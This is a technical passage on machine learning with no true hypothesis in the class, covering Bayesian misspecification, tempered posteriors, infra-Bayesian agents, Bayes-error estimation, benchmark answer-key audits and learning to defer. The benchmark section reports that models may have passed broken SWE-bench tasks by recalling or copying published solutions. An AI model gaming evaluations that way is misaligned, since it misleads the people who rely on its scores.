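No deterministic learner can bring the multiplier below 2 in general. Suppose the class contains only "always ill" and "always healthy", and every label contradicts the learner's prediction. The learner errs in all 10,000 rounds, but one of the two rules errs at most 5,000 times. Randomizing the predictions removes this problem. The learner draws a rule with probability proportional to its weight and follows it, so its chance of a mistake in round t is the share of weight on wrong rules, p_t. Let each mistake multiply a rule's weight by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, the total weight then shrinks in each round by a factor of at most e^(−ηp_t + η²/8).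 Over T rounds, with M now the expected number of mistakes, comparing the total with the best rule's weight gives

M − m ≤ ln|H|/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule. The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln|H|/T), where it equals √(T ln|H|/2). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186 extra mistakes, and the best η is 0.074, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 7 percent. The bound holds for every sequence of labels. Unlike halving's limit of 9, it grows with √T, but as a share of all rounds it falls from 1.9 percent at 10,000 rounds to 0.19 percent at a million. The rules can also be human experts, as in online versions of learning to defer.

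### Bayes' rule as a way of voting

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. If every hypothesis assigns probability 1 to its own predictions, a single mistake reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero. With equal priors, the learner then predicts as the halving algorithm does. Once every hypothesis has made a mistake, rescaling would require dividing zero by zero.

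Hypotheses that allow for errors avoid this. If the learner assumes each rule is wrong with probability θ, a mistake multiplies a rule's weight by θ/(1 − θ) relative to a rule that was right. With θ = 1/3 the factor is one half, as in the weighted majority example. With θ = 10 percent it is one ninth. The regret bound above relies on a much milder factor of 0.93, which corresponds to θ = 48 percent, so that learner updates as if every rule were barely better than a coin toss, even if the best rule errs on only 10 percent of cases.

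Bayesian hypotheses are probability models, so the relevant assumption is the third sense of realizability from the first section, that one of the models is the true distribution. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens when it fails. For a finite set of models and independent observations, the posterior concentrates on whichever model has the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution. If p is the true distribution and q a model, the divergence is

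D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

summed over the possible outcomes x. It is zero only when q = p. Otherwise it measures how much log-probability the model loses to the truth per observation, on average.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and the only models give heads a probability of 0.3 or 0.9. Their divergences are

0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

and

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311.

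The learner settles on the model that gives heads a probability of 0.3. If it starts with equal priors, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses it favours that model by about 150,000 to 1. It therefore predicts tails every time and errs on 60 percent of tosses, while the 0.9 model would predict heads and err on 40 percent. The learner rejects the 0.9 model because that model gives tails a probability of only 0.1. Each tail is seven times as probable under the 0.3 model, while each head is only three times as probable under the 0.9 model. A learner that weighted the models by how many mistakes they made would end up predicting heads.

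Berk showed that the posterior need not converge, and that more than one model can remain possible in the limit. If the coin landed heads 63.9 percent of the time, the two divergences would be equal. The log odds would then wander without a trend, and the learner would repeatedly go from near certainty in one model to near certainty in the other. For infinite sets of models, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence if the prior and the size of the set meet additional conditions.

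A learner that updates more slowly can do better on the coin. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies a rule that moves belief only a fraction γ of the way towards the Bayesian update, with γ shrinking over time, for example as 1/n. It proves that the rule's predictions converge to the mixture of the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. For the coin, an equal mixture of 0.3 and 0.9 gives exactly 0.6. At equal belief, a head would lower a Bayesian's probability for the 0.3 model from 50 to 25 percent, and a tail would raise it to 87.5 percent. Because heads come up 60 percent of the time, these moves cancel on average. Small steps let them average out, while full Bayesian steps push belief towards certainty in one model. The slow learner predicts heads and errs on 40 percent of tosses, although it never settles on either model.

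### Failure with unlimited data

In the coin example, Bayesian updating finds the model with the smallest divergence, but that model makes the worse predictions. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, found a different failure. They turned each classifier into a probability model by the common assumption that it errs with the same probability θ on every input. The model with the smallest divergence then belongs to the classifier with the lowest error, as long as that error is below one half. The posterior settles on that classifier if the class has finite VC dimension, but they constructed a task with a class of infinite VC dimension on which it never does.

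The class contains one good rule, which errs on 20 percent of cases, and an endless list of bad ones. On the 70 percent of cases that are hard, each bad rule in effect tosses its own fair coin. Every bad rule is right on the other 30 percent, so each has an error rate of 35 percent. Because there are so many bad rules, some will have been right about every case so far by luck. The chance that a given bad rule has guessed n hard cases correctly is 2⁻ⁿ, so the learner must look through about 2ⁿ rules to find one that has.

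Bayes' rule penalizes a hypothesis for a low prior as well as for its mistakes, and both penalties can be counted in bits, where each bit halves the hypothesis's probability. The prior in the construction falls roughly as 1/k along the list. In a long sample, the lucky rule's penalty for its position on the list is about 700 bits per thousand cases. The good rule has almost no penalty for its position, but its 20 percent error rate adds 722 bits per thousand cases. The lucky rule therefore gains 22 bits on the good rule, a factor of about four million, with every thousand cases. As the sample grows, a lucky rule from further down the list replaces the current one, and its error on new cases is still 35 percent. The largest gap in error that the construction allows is about 16 percentage points, when the best error is 20 percent.

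The problem comes from assuming that errors are equally likely everywhere. Giving the good rule a large prior probability doesn't prevent it, though a prior that falls faster along the list reduces the possible gap. The weaker form of realizability doesn't prevent it either, since the result also holds in a version of the task where the good rule is Bayes-optimal and errs only on hard cases.

A Bayesian could reply that Bayes' rule was never meant for false models. Grünwald and Langford answer that people use it with false models all the time, because they seldom know how the noise in their data arises. They concede that the conversion they used is more common for classifiers with real-valued outputs than for the yes-or-no rules in their proof. They also show that another method succeeds with the same prior P. It chooses the rule c with the lowest value of

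L̂(c) + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln n)/(2n)),

where L̂(c) is its error rate on n examples. In a long sample this score approaches 0.20 for the good rule and 0.49 for the lucky one.

### Slowing the update

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports similar behaviour in ordinary regression. Half of the data points were scattered around a flat line with normal noise, and the other half all fell at one spot exactly on the line. The models included the flat line, but each model used the same noise level everywhere. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured ever more complicated curves, which predicted badly.

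Their explanation is that the posterior blends many models, and the blend can have a better logarithmic score than any single model in the class. In the coin example, an equal blend of 0.3 and 0.9 gives the correct probability, 0.6, although both models are wrong. In the regression problem, the posterior gives weight to curves that predict badly by squared error because their blend has a good logarithmic score.

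The remedy is a tempered posterior, which is proportional to

prior × likelihood^τ,

where the likelihood is the probability that a model gives to all the data. Setting τ = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and τ = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the classification example, τ = 0.9 reduces the cost of the good rule's mistakes from 722 bits to 650. The lucky rule's 700 bits come from its prior, which tempering doesn't touch, so the good rule wins. The randomized voting scheme with η = 0.074 also amounts to strong tempering. For rules that claim an error rate of 10 percent, it has the same effect as τ = 0.034.

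Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses τ by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. It scores the individual models in the posterior instead of their blend, so the blend's advantage doesn't distort the choice. In one regression with 100 data points, it chose a τ of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as standard Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen left open how often real data cause the problem.

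Tempering would not help with the coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, τ = 0.4 reduces the odds from 150,000 to 1 to about 118 to 1, but they still favour the wrong prediction and continue to grow with more tosses. More generally, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has concentrated, every τ within a fixed range gives almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Tempering can still matter in small samples, or where the standard posterior fails to concentrate, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions.

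Choosing τ is also still difficult. In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing it by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this check cannot distinguish between values of τ in the standard Gaussian linear model.

### An agent smaller than its world

A statistician can often enlarge a false model, but an agent that acts in the world may be unable to enlarge its hypothesis class enough to include a true hypothesis, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps others that predict it. Suppose a rival runs a copy of a halving learner with hypothesis class H and always produces the label that the learner doesn't predict, so the learner errs in every round. If some rule in H described the rival's behaviour, the learner would make at most log₂|H| mistakes, so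 H can't contain such a rule. Adding one wouldn't help, because that would change the learner and therefore the rival.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains strategies that do well against all its members is still an open problem.

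Limited computing power also prevents an agent from modeling the world exactly, because an exact model would have to reproduce the agent's own computation along with everything else. This matters less when a rough hypothesis is enough. Someone can learn a coin's bias without simulating its flight, and the difficulty of learning depends on the whole hypothesis class, not on how much computation a single hypothesis takes. But it is hard to imagine a class that contains an exact description of the universe and that people could write down and an agent could learn.

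When no hypothesis is true, the usual response is to seek agnostic guarantees, but Kosoy and Pathak note that these are hard to obtain outside supervised learning. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. In a bandit problem, where it repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees only that arm's result, regret grows with the square root of the number of arms. With 1,000 unrelated arms and 10,000 rounds, regret is on the order of √(1,000 × 10,000), or about 3,200, compared with 186 for a learner that sees every arm's result.

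### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, typically a closed, convex set called a credal set. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. It values each course of action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the course with the highest value.

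*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both probabilities in every round. The agent chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. The agent's hypothesis that the probabilities stay within these ranges can be true even if the process is too complex for the agent to model.

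An agent that updates a set of distributions by conditioning each one on what happened could abandon a plan that it had rated best in advance. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the agent therefore also records the expected reward from histories that the observation has ruled out, and adds it to later evaluations as a fixed amount. If the set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

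Some hypothesis in the class must still be true. If the second arm could pay with a probability of only 0.2, the guarantee of 0.4 would be false. The standard of success is also lower than in agnostic learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy seeks regret bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class. Regret here is the shortfall from the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. If the second arm always paid with probability 0.8, an agent that earned only 0.4 per round would have no regret in this sense.

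The paper obtained regret of order √T against this standard for a broad class of problems, but gave no efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis constrains the average outcomes by linear equations. A simpler version, with regret of order T^(2/3), starts with a narrow estimate of the outcomes each arm allows, plays the arm with the best worst case, and widens the estimate whenever an observed average falls outside it. Several small generalizations of the special case are NP-hard.

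Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and compared it with Bayesian agents. In their main experiment, one arm gives a reward more often than the other, but in a "risky" world it occasionally loses 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior put the figure at 1 percent, its median regret was 609.6, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent still avoided the arm that could lose 1,000 points, and its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for that same Bayesian agent with a correct prior.

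The experiment therefore measures the harm from a badly wrong prior more than any general weakness of Bayesian methods. In the example with the two payment ranges, Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to the first arm, even if that arm keeps paying more, because the higher payments might be a lure to make it switch. They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose optimally at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. So far the implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which actions do not change the state of the world, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

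## How can one tell whether an error-free hypothesis exists?

Data can refute realizability but cannot prove it. If no rule in the class fits a sample perfectly, none is error-free, because an error-free rule would have done so. If some rule does fit perfectly, L\* may still be above zero. The fit is evidence that L\* is small only if the class could not have fitted arbitrary labels equally well.

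In the first section, one healthy patient with a score of 72 ruled out an error-free cutoff. Two patients with the same score and different diagnoses would rule out any error-free rule that uses only the score. Neither observation shows how large L\* is, since a single such patient in a million would have the same effect.

A fit is harder to interpret. Twenty patients with different scores can be labeled in about a million ways (2²⁰), and cutoffs on the score can produce only 21 of them. If the labels came from coin tosses, some cutoff would fit about one sample in 50,000, so a fit is good evidence that the score matters. By the elimination argument in the second section, if one of 1,000 rules fits 991 random examples, one can be 95 percent confident that its error is at most 1 percent, and L\* is no higher than that. Someone who moves on to another class whenever nothing fits has to count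 all the rules they were prepared to try. With ten classes of 1,000 rules each, the same guarantee requires 1,221 examples. If the class can fit any labels, a fit is certain in advance and is no evidence about L\*.

### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks come close to that extreme. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, 50,000 of them for training. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images both times. On new images, it was right 86 percent of the time after training on the true labels and 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing, after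 training on the random ones.

When labels are random, no rule has an expected accuracy above 10 percent on new cases, so L\* is 90 percent. Yet the network's training error was zero. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, Inception fit 95 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that some two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n inputs, where k is the number of measurements per input. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, this comes to about 103,000 weights. Their Inception network, which has a different design, had 1.6 million.

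For networks, even a failure to fit is inconclusive, because the training method may have missed weights that would work. AlexNet, an older image network, matched 99.8 percent of the random CIFAR-10 labels without a penalty on large weights, but its training failed to converge when Zhang and colleagues added one. Linear programming can establish that no halfspace fits a sample, but gradient descent, the usual training method for networks, cannot establish the same for a network.

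It remains surprising that networks trained on true labels do so well on new images, given that they could have fitted any labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review later researchers' explanations for this "benign interpolation". Most appeal to simplicity, on the grounds that training tends to find a simple network among the many that fit the data, for instance one with small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class, and that no theorem connects a single network's simplicity with its error on new cases. Expecting low error from a simple network therefore requires an assumption about the task. That assumption may well suit photographs with their true labels, but zero training error doesn't confirm it, since the same networks also reach zero on random labels.

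### Testing a rule on fresh cases

Testing a rule on fresh cases avoids this difficulty because the flexibility of the class no longer matters. Suppose the clinic fixes a rule and then tries it on 300 new patients. A rule with error ε makes no mistakes on them with probability (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when ε is 0.99 percent. If the rule makes no mistakes, the clinic can be 95 percent confident that the rule's error is at most about 1 percent. With n patients and no mistakes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 patients, and no number of patients brings it to zero. One mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. That mistake also proves that this rule isn't error-free, although another rule in the class might be.

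The clinic has to choose the rule before it sees the test cases. If it tried 1,000 rules that each err on 2 percent of patients, about two of them would classify all 300 cases correctly, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that their error rates were below 1 percent.

L\* cannot exceed the error of any rule in the class, so this test also gives an upper limit on L\*. The test can't show that L\* is above zero. To show that, the clinic needs an estimate of the error that no rule can avoid.

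### Estimating the error floor

No rule has an error below the Bayes error, so estimating the Bayes error gives an estimated lower limit on L\*. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) over a sample of cases, where p(x) is again the probability of a positive label given the input. With 10,000 cases, the average is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with 95 percent confidence. The method doesn't require training a classifier or seeing the inputs, but it does require p(x) for each case, which is hard to obtain.

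A single label per case is useless because treating it as a probability of 0 or 1 makes every term zero, but two labels per case already work quite well. At the clinic with overlapping scores, 12.9 percent of pairs of patients with the same score have different diagnoses. Each of these pairs counts as p(x) = ½ and the other pairs contribute zero, so the estimate is half of 12.9 percent, or 6.45 percent, compared with a true Bayes error of 7 percent.

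*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this kind of estimate is never too high on average. If p(x) is bounded away from one half, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels per case. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image, the paper's bound on the shortfall is 0.28 percentage points, compared with 56 for the earlier bound.

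These results assume that each label is an independent draw from the true probabilities, given what the classifier sees. Human labels may not meet this assumption. If all the doctors at a clinic wrongly believe that patients between 60 and 70 are healthy, they will agree and the estimated error floor will be zero. If the doctors are careless, they will disagree about easy cases and the estimate will be too high.

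Human labels of the CIFAR-10 test images illustrate the problem. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 images by online workers, about 51 per image. The workers agreed about most images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports an uncertainty score below 0.1 for more than 80 percent of them and finds that classifiers' mistakes tend to be on the more uncertain images.

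Ishida and colleagues merged the ten categories into two, such as animals and artefacts, and estimated the floor from these judgments. A newer network, the Vision Transformer, had an error below this estimate. On one such grouping, its error was 0.05 percent, or 5 images in 10,000. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted the test images, but its error was also below the estimate on a fresh test set.

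Ishida and colleagues concluded that the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10H labels came from different processes. The creators of CIFAR-10 found photographs by searching for a category name, shrank them and then had people remove the wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the workers' judgments instead, the network's error was level with the estimated floor or slightly above it. The estimate is therefore a floor on the error in predicting which category a randomly chosen worker will give an image. L\* can be much lower for the original labels.

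They also collected repeated labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The estimated floor was 3.48 percent for separating shirts, dresses, coats and other tops from the remaining items. A ResNet-18 network erred on 3.85 percent of labels drawn from the same annotators. If those labels satisfy the assumption, L\* for ResNet-18 networks lies between these figures, apart from sampling error, so the labels are not realizable by that class of networks.

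Sometimes the only information about p(x) is a doctor's stated confidence. Even if that confidence is well calibrated, it can give the wrong estimate of the Bayes error. At the clinic with the sharp cutoff at 60, a doctor who gives every patient a 40 percent chance of disease is perfectly calibrated, because 40 percent of patients have it. Averaging his answers gives an estimated error floor of 40 percent, but the Bayes error is zero.

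Ushio and colleagues instead require that the stated confidence rise whenever p(x) does, and that each case have one label drawn from the true probabilities. The doctor who gives everyone the same answer does not meet the first requirement. They sort the cases by confidence and replace the confidences with the non-decreasing values closest to the labels in squared error. If four patients in order of rising confidence are healthy, ill, healthy and ill, the new values are 0, ½, ½ and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 25 percent. The estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows.

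Ishida and colleagues applied a similar idea to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They used the final decisions to convert reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated floor ranged from 6.8 percent in 2017 to 9.6 percent in 2022. This estimate assumes that the conference accepts each paper at random with the probability its scores imply. If the organizers also consider information that the scores leave out, a predictor that used it could have an error rate below the estimated floor. Ushio and colleagues interpret such a floor as the rate at which an ideal reviewer would reject good papers or accept bad ones. That interpretation goes beyond the data, which contain the conference's decisions but no independent measure of a paper's quality.

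### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key also raise the measured error. Correcting the key removes this added error but not the Bayes error of the true labels. Audits in 2026 found many answer-key errors in three benchmarks for leading AI models.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix a reported fault without seeing the tests used to check the fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious defects in 82 (59.4 percent). Because these problems were selected for difficulty, that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark.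 At least 16.4 percent of the full set has serious defects, and the share could be higher because the other 362 problems had no such audit.

In 49 of the defective problems, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a function name that isn't in the description. In another 26, they check for features that the description doesn't mention. These defects resemble Bayes error, since the description doesn't determine which fixes will pass. A fuller description or fairer tests would remove them.

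OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI also counts tasks as broken when their tests let incomplete fixes pass.

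FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Reviewers for Epoch AI, which runs it, once rechecked a random subsample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that 42 percent of the original 350 problems had errors. Epoch had corrected 135 of them and removed 12. A random sample can give a good estimate of the share of problems with errors, but only if reviewers find the errors in the sample.

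| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Defective items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter, out of 731 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

### What a score near 100 percent means on a flawed test

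If correct fixes always failed the tests for the 82 defective problems in SWE-bench Verified, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 percent. To score 95 percent, a model would have to pass at least 57 of the 82. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. A very high score on such a test may depend partly on remembering published solutions.

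Scores on SWE-bench Pro had already passed this point. In eight months, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent, or 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests were the main defect in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those passes were on tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. A model can sometimes use the conventions of the surrounding code to guess what such tests require. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

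If a mathematics test has wrong answers in its key, a system can get a perfect score only by giving those wrong answers. A perfect score on a corrected test is much better evidence of accuracy, but like any check on fresh cases, it cannot rule out a small error rate. Even if the 43 problems that remain in FrontierMath's hardest tier were a random sample of similar problems, a system that solved them all could still have an error rate of up to 6.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

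## When can a human and a classifier together be error-free?

A task on which every classifier in a class makes mistakes may still have an error-free solution if a human decides some of the cases. In learning to defer, a learner trains two rules. The classifier h predicts a label, and the rejector r decides for each input x whether to use that prediction or to send the case to a human, whose behaviour stays fixed. The system error is the error rate of the whole arrangement,

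L(h, r) = P(r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y) + P(r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y),

where r(x) = 1 means deferral and m is the human's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, mention content moderation as an application, in which an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognize as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, prefer deferral over showing the human the classifier's prediction as advice, because people tend to rely too much on such advice when it is wrong.

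Training data for a human-classifier pair must include both the true label and the human's answer. For a chest X-ray, the label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the answer from another radiologist who works with the system. Zero system error then means that the system always agrees with the consensus, even where the consensus is wrong.

### How a pair can be perfect when neither member is

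In the earlier clinic example, the disease produces scores from 60 to 90, a harmless condition produces all higher scores, and the best cutoff errs on 10 percent of patients. A doctor who always recognizes the harmless condition but misdiagnoses a fifth of everyone else errs on 18 percent of patients. If the rejector sends this doctor everyone who scores above 90 and h₆₀ decides the other cases, the pair makes no mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues describe the same situation for halfspaces, where the human is perfect in one region and a halfspace can separate the labels everywhere else.

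An interval rule could have replaced the doctor at this clinic, but no rule can replace a human who has information that the model lacks. Suppose an X-ray determines the diagnosis in 70 percent of cases and leaves two diagnoses equally likely in the other 30 percent. A radiologist who also reads the patient's records misdiagnoses 10 percent of each kind of case. The best pair leaves the clear X-rays to the classifier and sends the unclear ones to her.

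| | Clear X-rays (70%) | Unclear X-rays (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| Radiologist | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Best pair | 0% | 10% | 3% |

The pair's error rate is less than a third of the radiologist's alone, but the pair would be error-free only if she made no mistakes on the unclear X-rays. Her mistakes on the clear ones don't matter, because the classifier handles those.

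Her access to the records is essential. If she saw only the X-ray, she would be wrong about half of the unclear cases, and the best pair would err on 15 percent of all cases, like the classifier alone. In general, a human whose answers depend only on the classifier's inputs and on chance errs on each input at least as often as the Bayes-optimal rule does. Such a human can make up for a classifier class that is too simple, but cannot bring the system error below the Bayes error.

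### The lowest possible system error

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if the learner may use any rules at all, the best pair can be found one input at a time. The classifier predicts the most probable label, and the rejector defers whenever the human is at least as likely to be right. With two labels, let p(x) be the probability of a positive label at input x, and e(x) the probability that the human errs there. The lowest possible system error is then the average over inputs of

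min(p(x), 1 − p(x), e(x)),

which is the smaller of the classifier's and the human's error probabilities. For the X-rays this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 3 percent. The average is zero only if, apart from inputs that never occur, the input either determines the label or belongs to a case that the human always gets right.

Restricting the class of rejectors can raise the error above this floor. Suppose a clinic's patients are all healthy below a score of 40 and all ill above 70, and the score doesn't help predict who is ill in between. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the doctor errs on 10 percent of patients at every score. A rejector that can defer an interval sends the doctor the patients from 40 to 70, for a system error of 3 percent. If the rejector can use only a single cutoff, the best option is to defer everyone who scores 40 or more, which doubles the error to 6 percent.

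The human's time may also be limited, so Mozannar and colleagues cap the share of cases that can be deferred. If the radiologist can read only 20 percent of the X-rays, the classifier has to guess on a third of the unclear ones, and the lowest system error rises from 3 to 7 percent. Even if the radiologist never erred, it would still be 5 percent.

A pair of classes H and R is realizable for a task and a particular human if some classifier in H and some rejector in R together have zero system error. Charusaie and colleagues make this assumption in their work on collecting human answers. It requires the human to be right on every case the rejector sends them, though the classifier can be wrong on those cases.

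### Training the classifier first or both rules together

The simplest way to build a classifier-rejector pair is in stages, first choosing the classifier with the lowest error over all cases and then the best rejector for that classifier. Joint training instead searches for the pair with the lowest system error. When the class of classifiers is too simple for the task, staged training may use up the classifier's limited flexibility on cases the human could have handled.

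Suppose 51 percent of patients score 50 and are ill, and 49 percent score 70 and are healthy. The classifier must label patients ill if they score above some cutoff and healthy otherwise. The doctor is right about the first group and wrong about the second. Staged training first picks the best cutoff for all patients, which labels everyone ill. The classifier and the doctor are then both wrong about the patients at 70, so no rejector can help, and the system error is 49 percent. Joint training finds a cutoff above 70, which labels everyone healthy, and sends the patients at 50 to the doctor. This system makes no mistakes, although its classifier alone would be wrong about 51 percent of patients, compared with 49 percent for the one from staged training.

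Charusaie and colleagues generalize this example. Let Δ be the largest gap in system error between staged and joint training, over all distributions and humans, for the most favourable classes with VC dimensions d(H) and d(R). Both methods have unlimited data and find their optimum exactly. The theorem states that

1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R)/d(H).

The lower bound uses d(H) + 1 inputs with a labelling that no classifier in H can produce. The inputs are equally common except for one, which is slightly rarer. The staged classifier misclassifies the rarest input, where the human is also wrong, while the jointly trained classifier misclassifies another input, where the human is right. The proof requires that H can fit any d(H) of the inputs, which is true of halfspaces but not of every class. It also requires that R can defer one of the two misclassified inputs without deferring the other.

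For the upper bound, Charusaie and colleagues chose classes in which each classifier labels at most d(H) inputs positive and each rejector defers at most d(R) inputs. By deferring inputs, joint training frees at most d(R) of the classifier's positive labels for other inputs. The d(R) least useful of the d(H) labels account for at most a fraction d(R)/d(H) of the error, and so for at most that much of the gap.

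For d(H) = 1,000 and d(R) = 10, the bounds are 0.1 and 1 percent. Charusaie and colleagues conclude that a richer classifier class makes the gap smaller, but the upper bound applies only to the most favourable classes. It can fail for halfspaces. No halfspace fits three inputs on a straight line labelled ill, healthy and ill, however many measurements there are. If the third input is slightly rarer than the others, and the human is right about the first and wrong about the third, staged training has a system error of almost one third, while joint training has none. Yet with 1,000 measurements and a rejector that uses a cutoff on one of them in either direction, the upper bound d(R)/d(H) would be only 0.2 percent.

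Experiments with particular models give some idea of the gap in less extreme cases. Charusaie and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was perfect on five of the ten categories and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random tasks with two groups of cases, one of which suited the human, and used linear rules for both classifier and rejector. Joint training was more accurate than staged training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only when the training loss ignored the classifier's performance on cases the human got right. With two other settings, the classifier was still trained to fit every case, and joint training did no better than staged training.

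### When human answers are scarce

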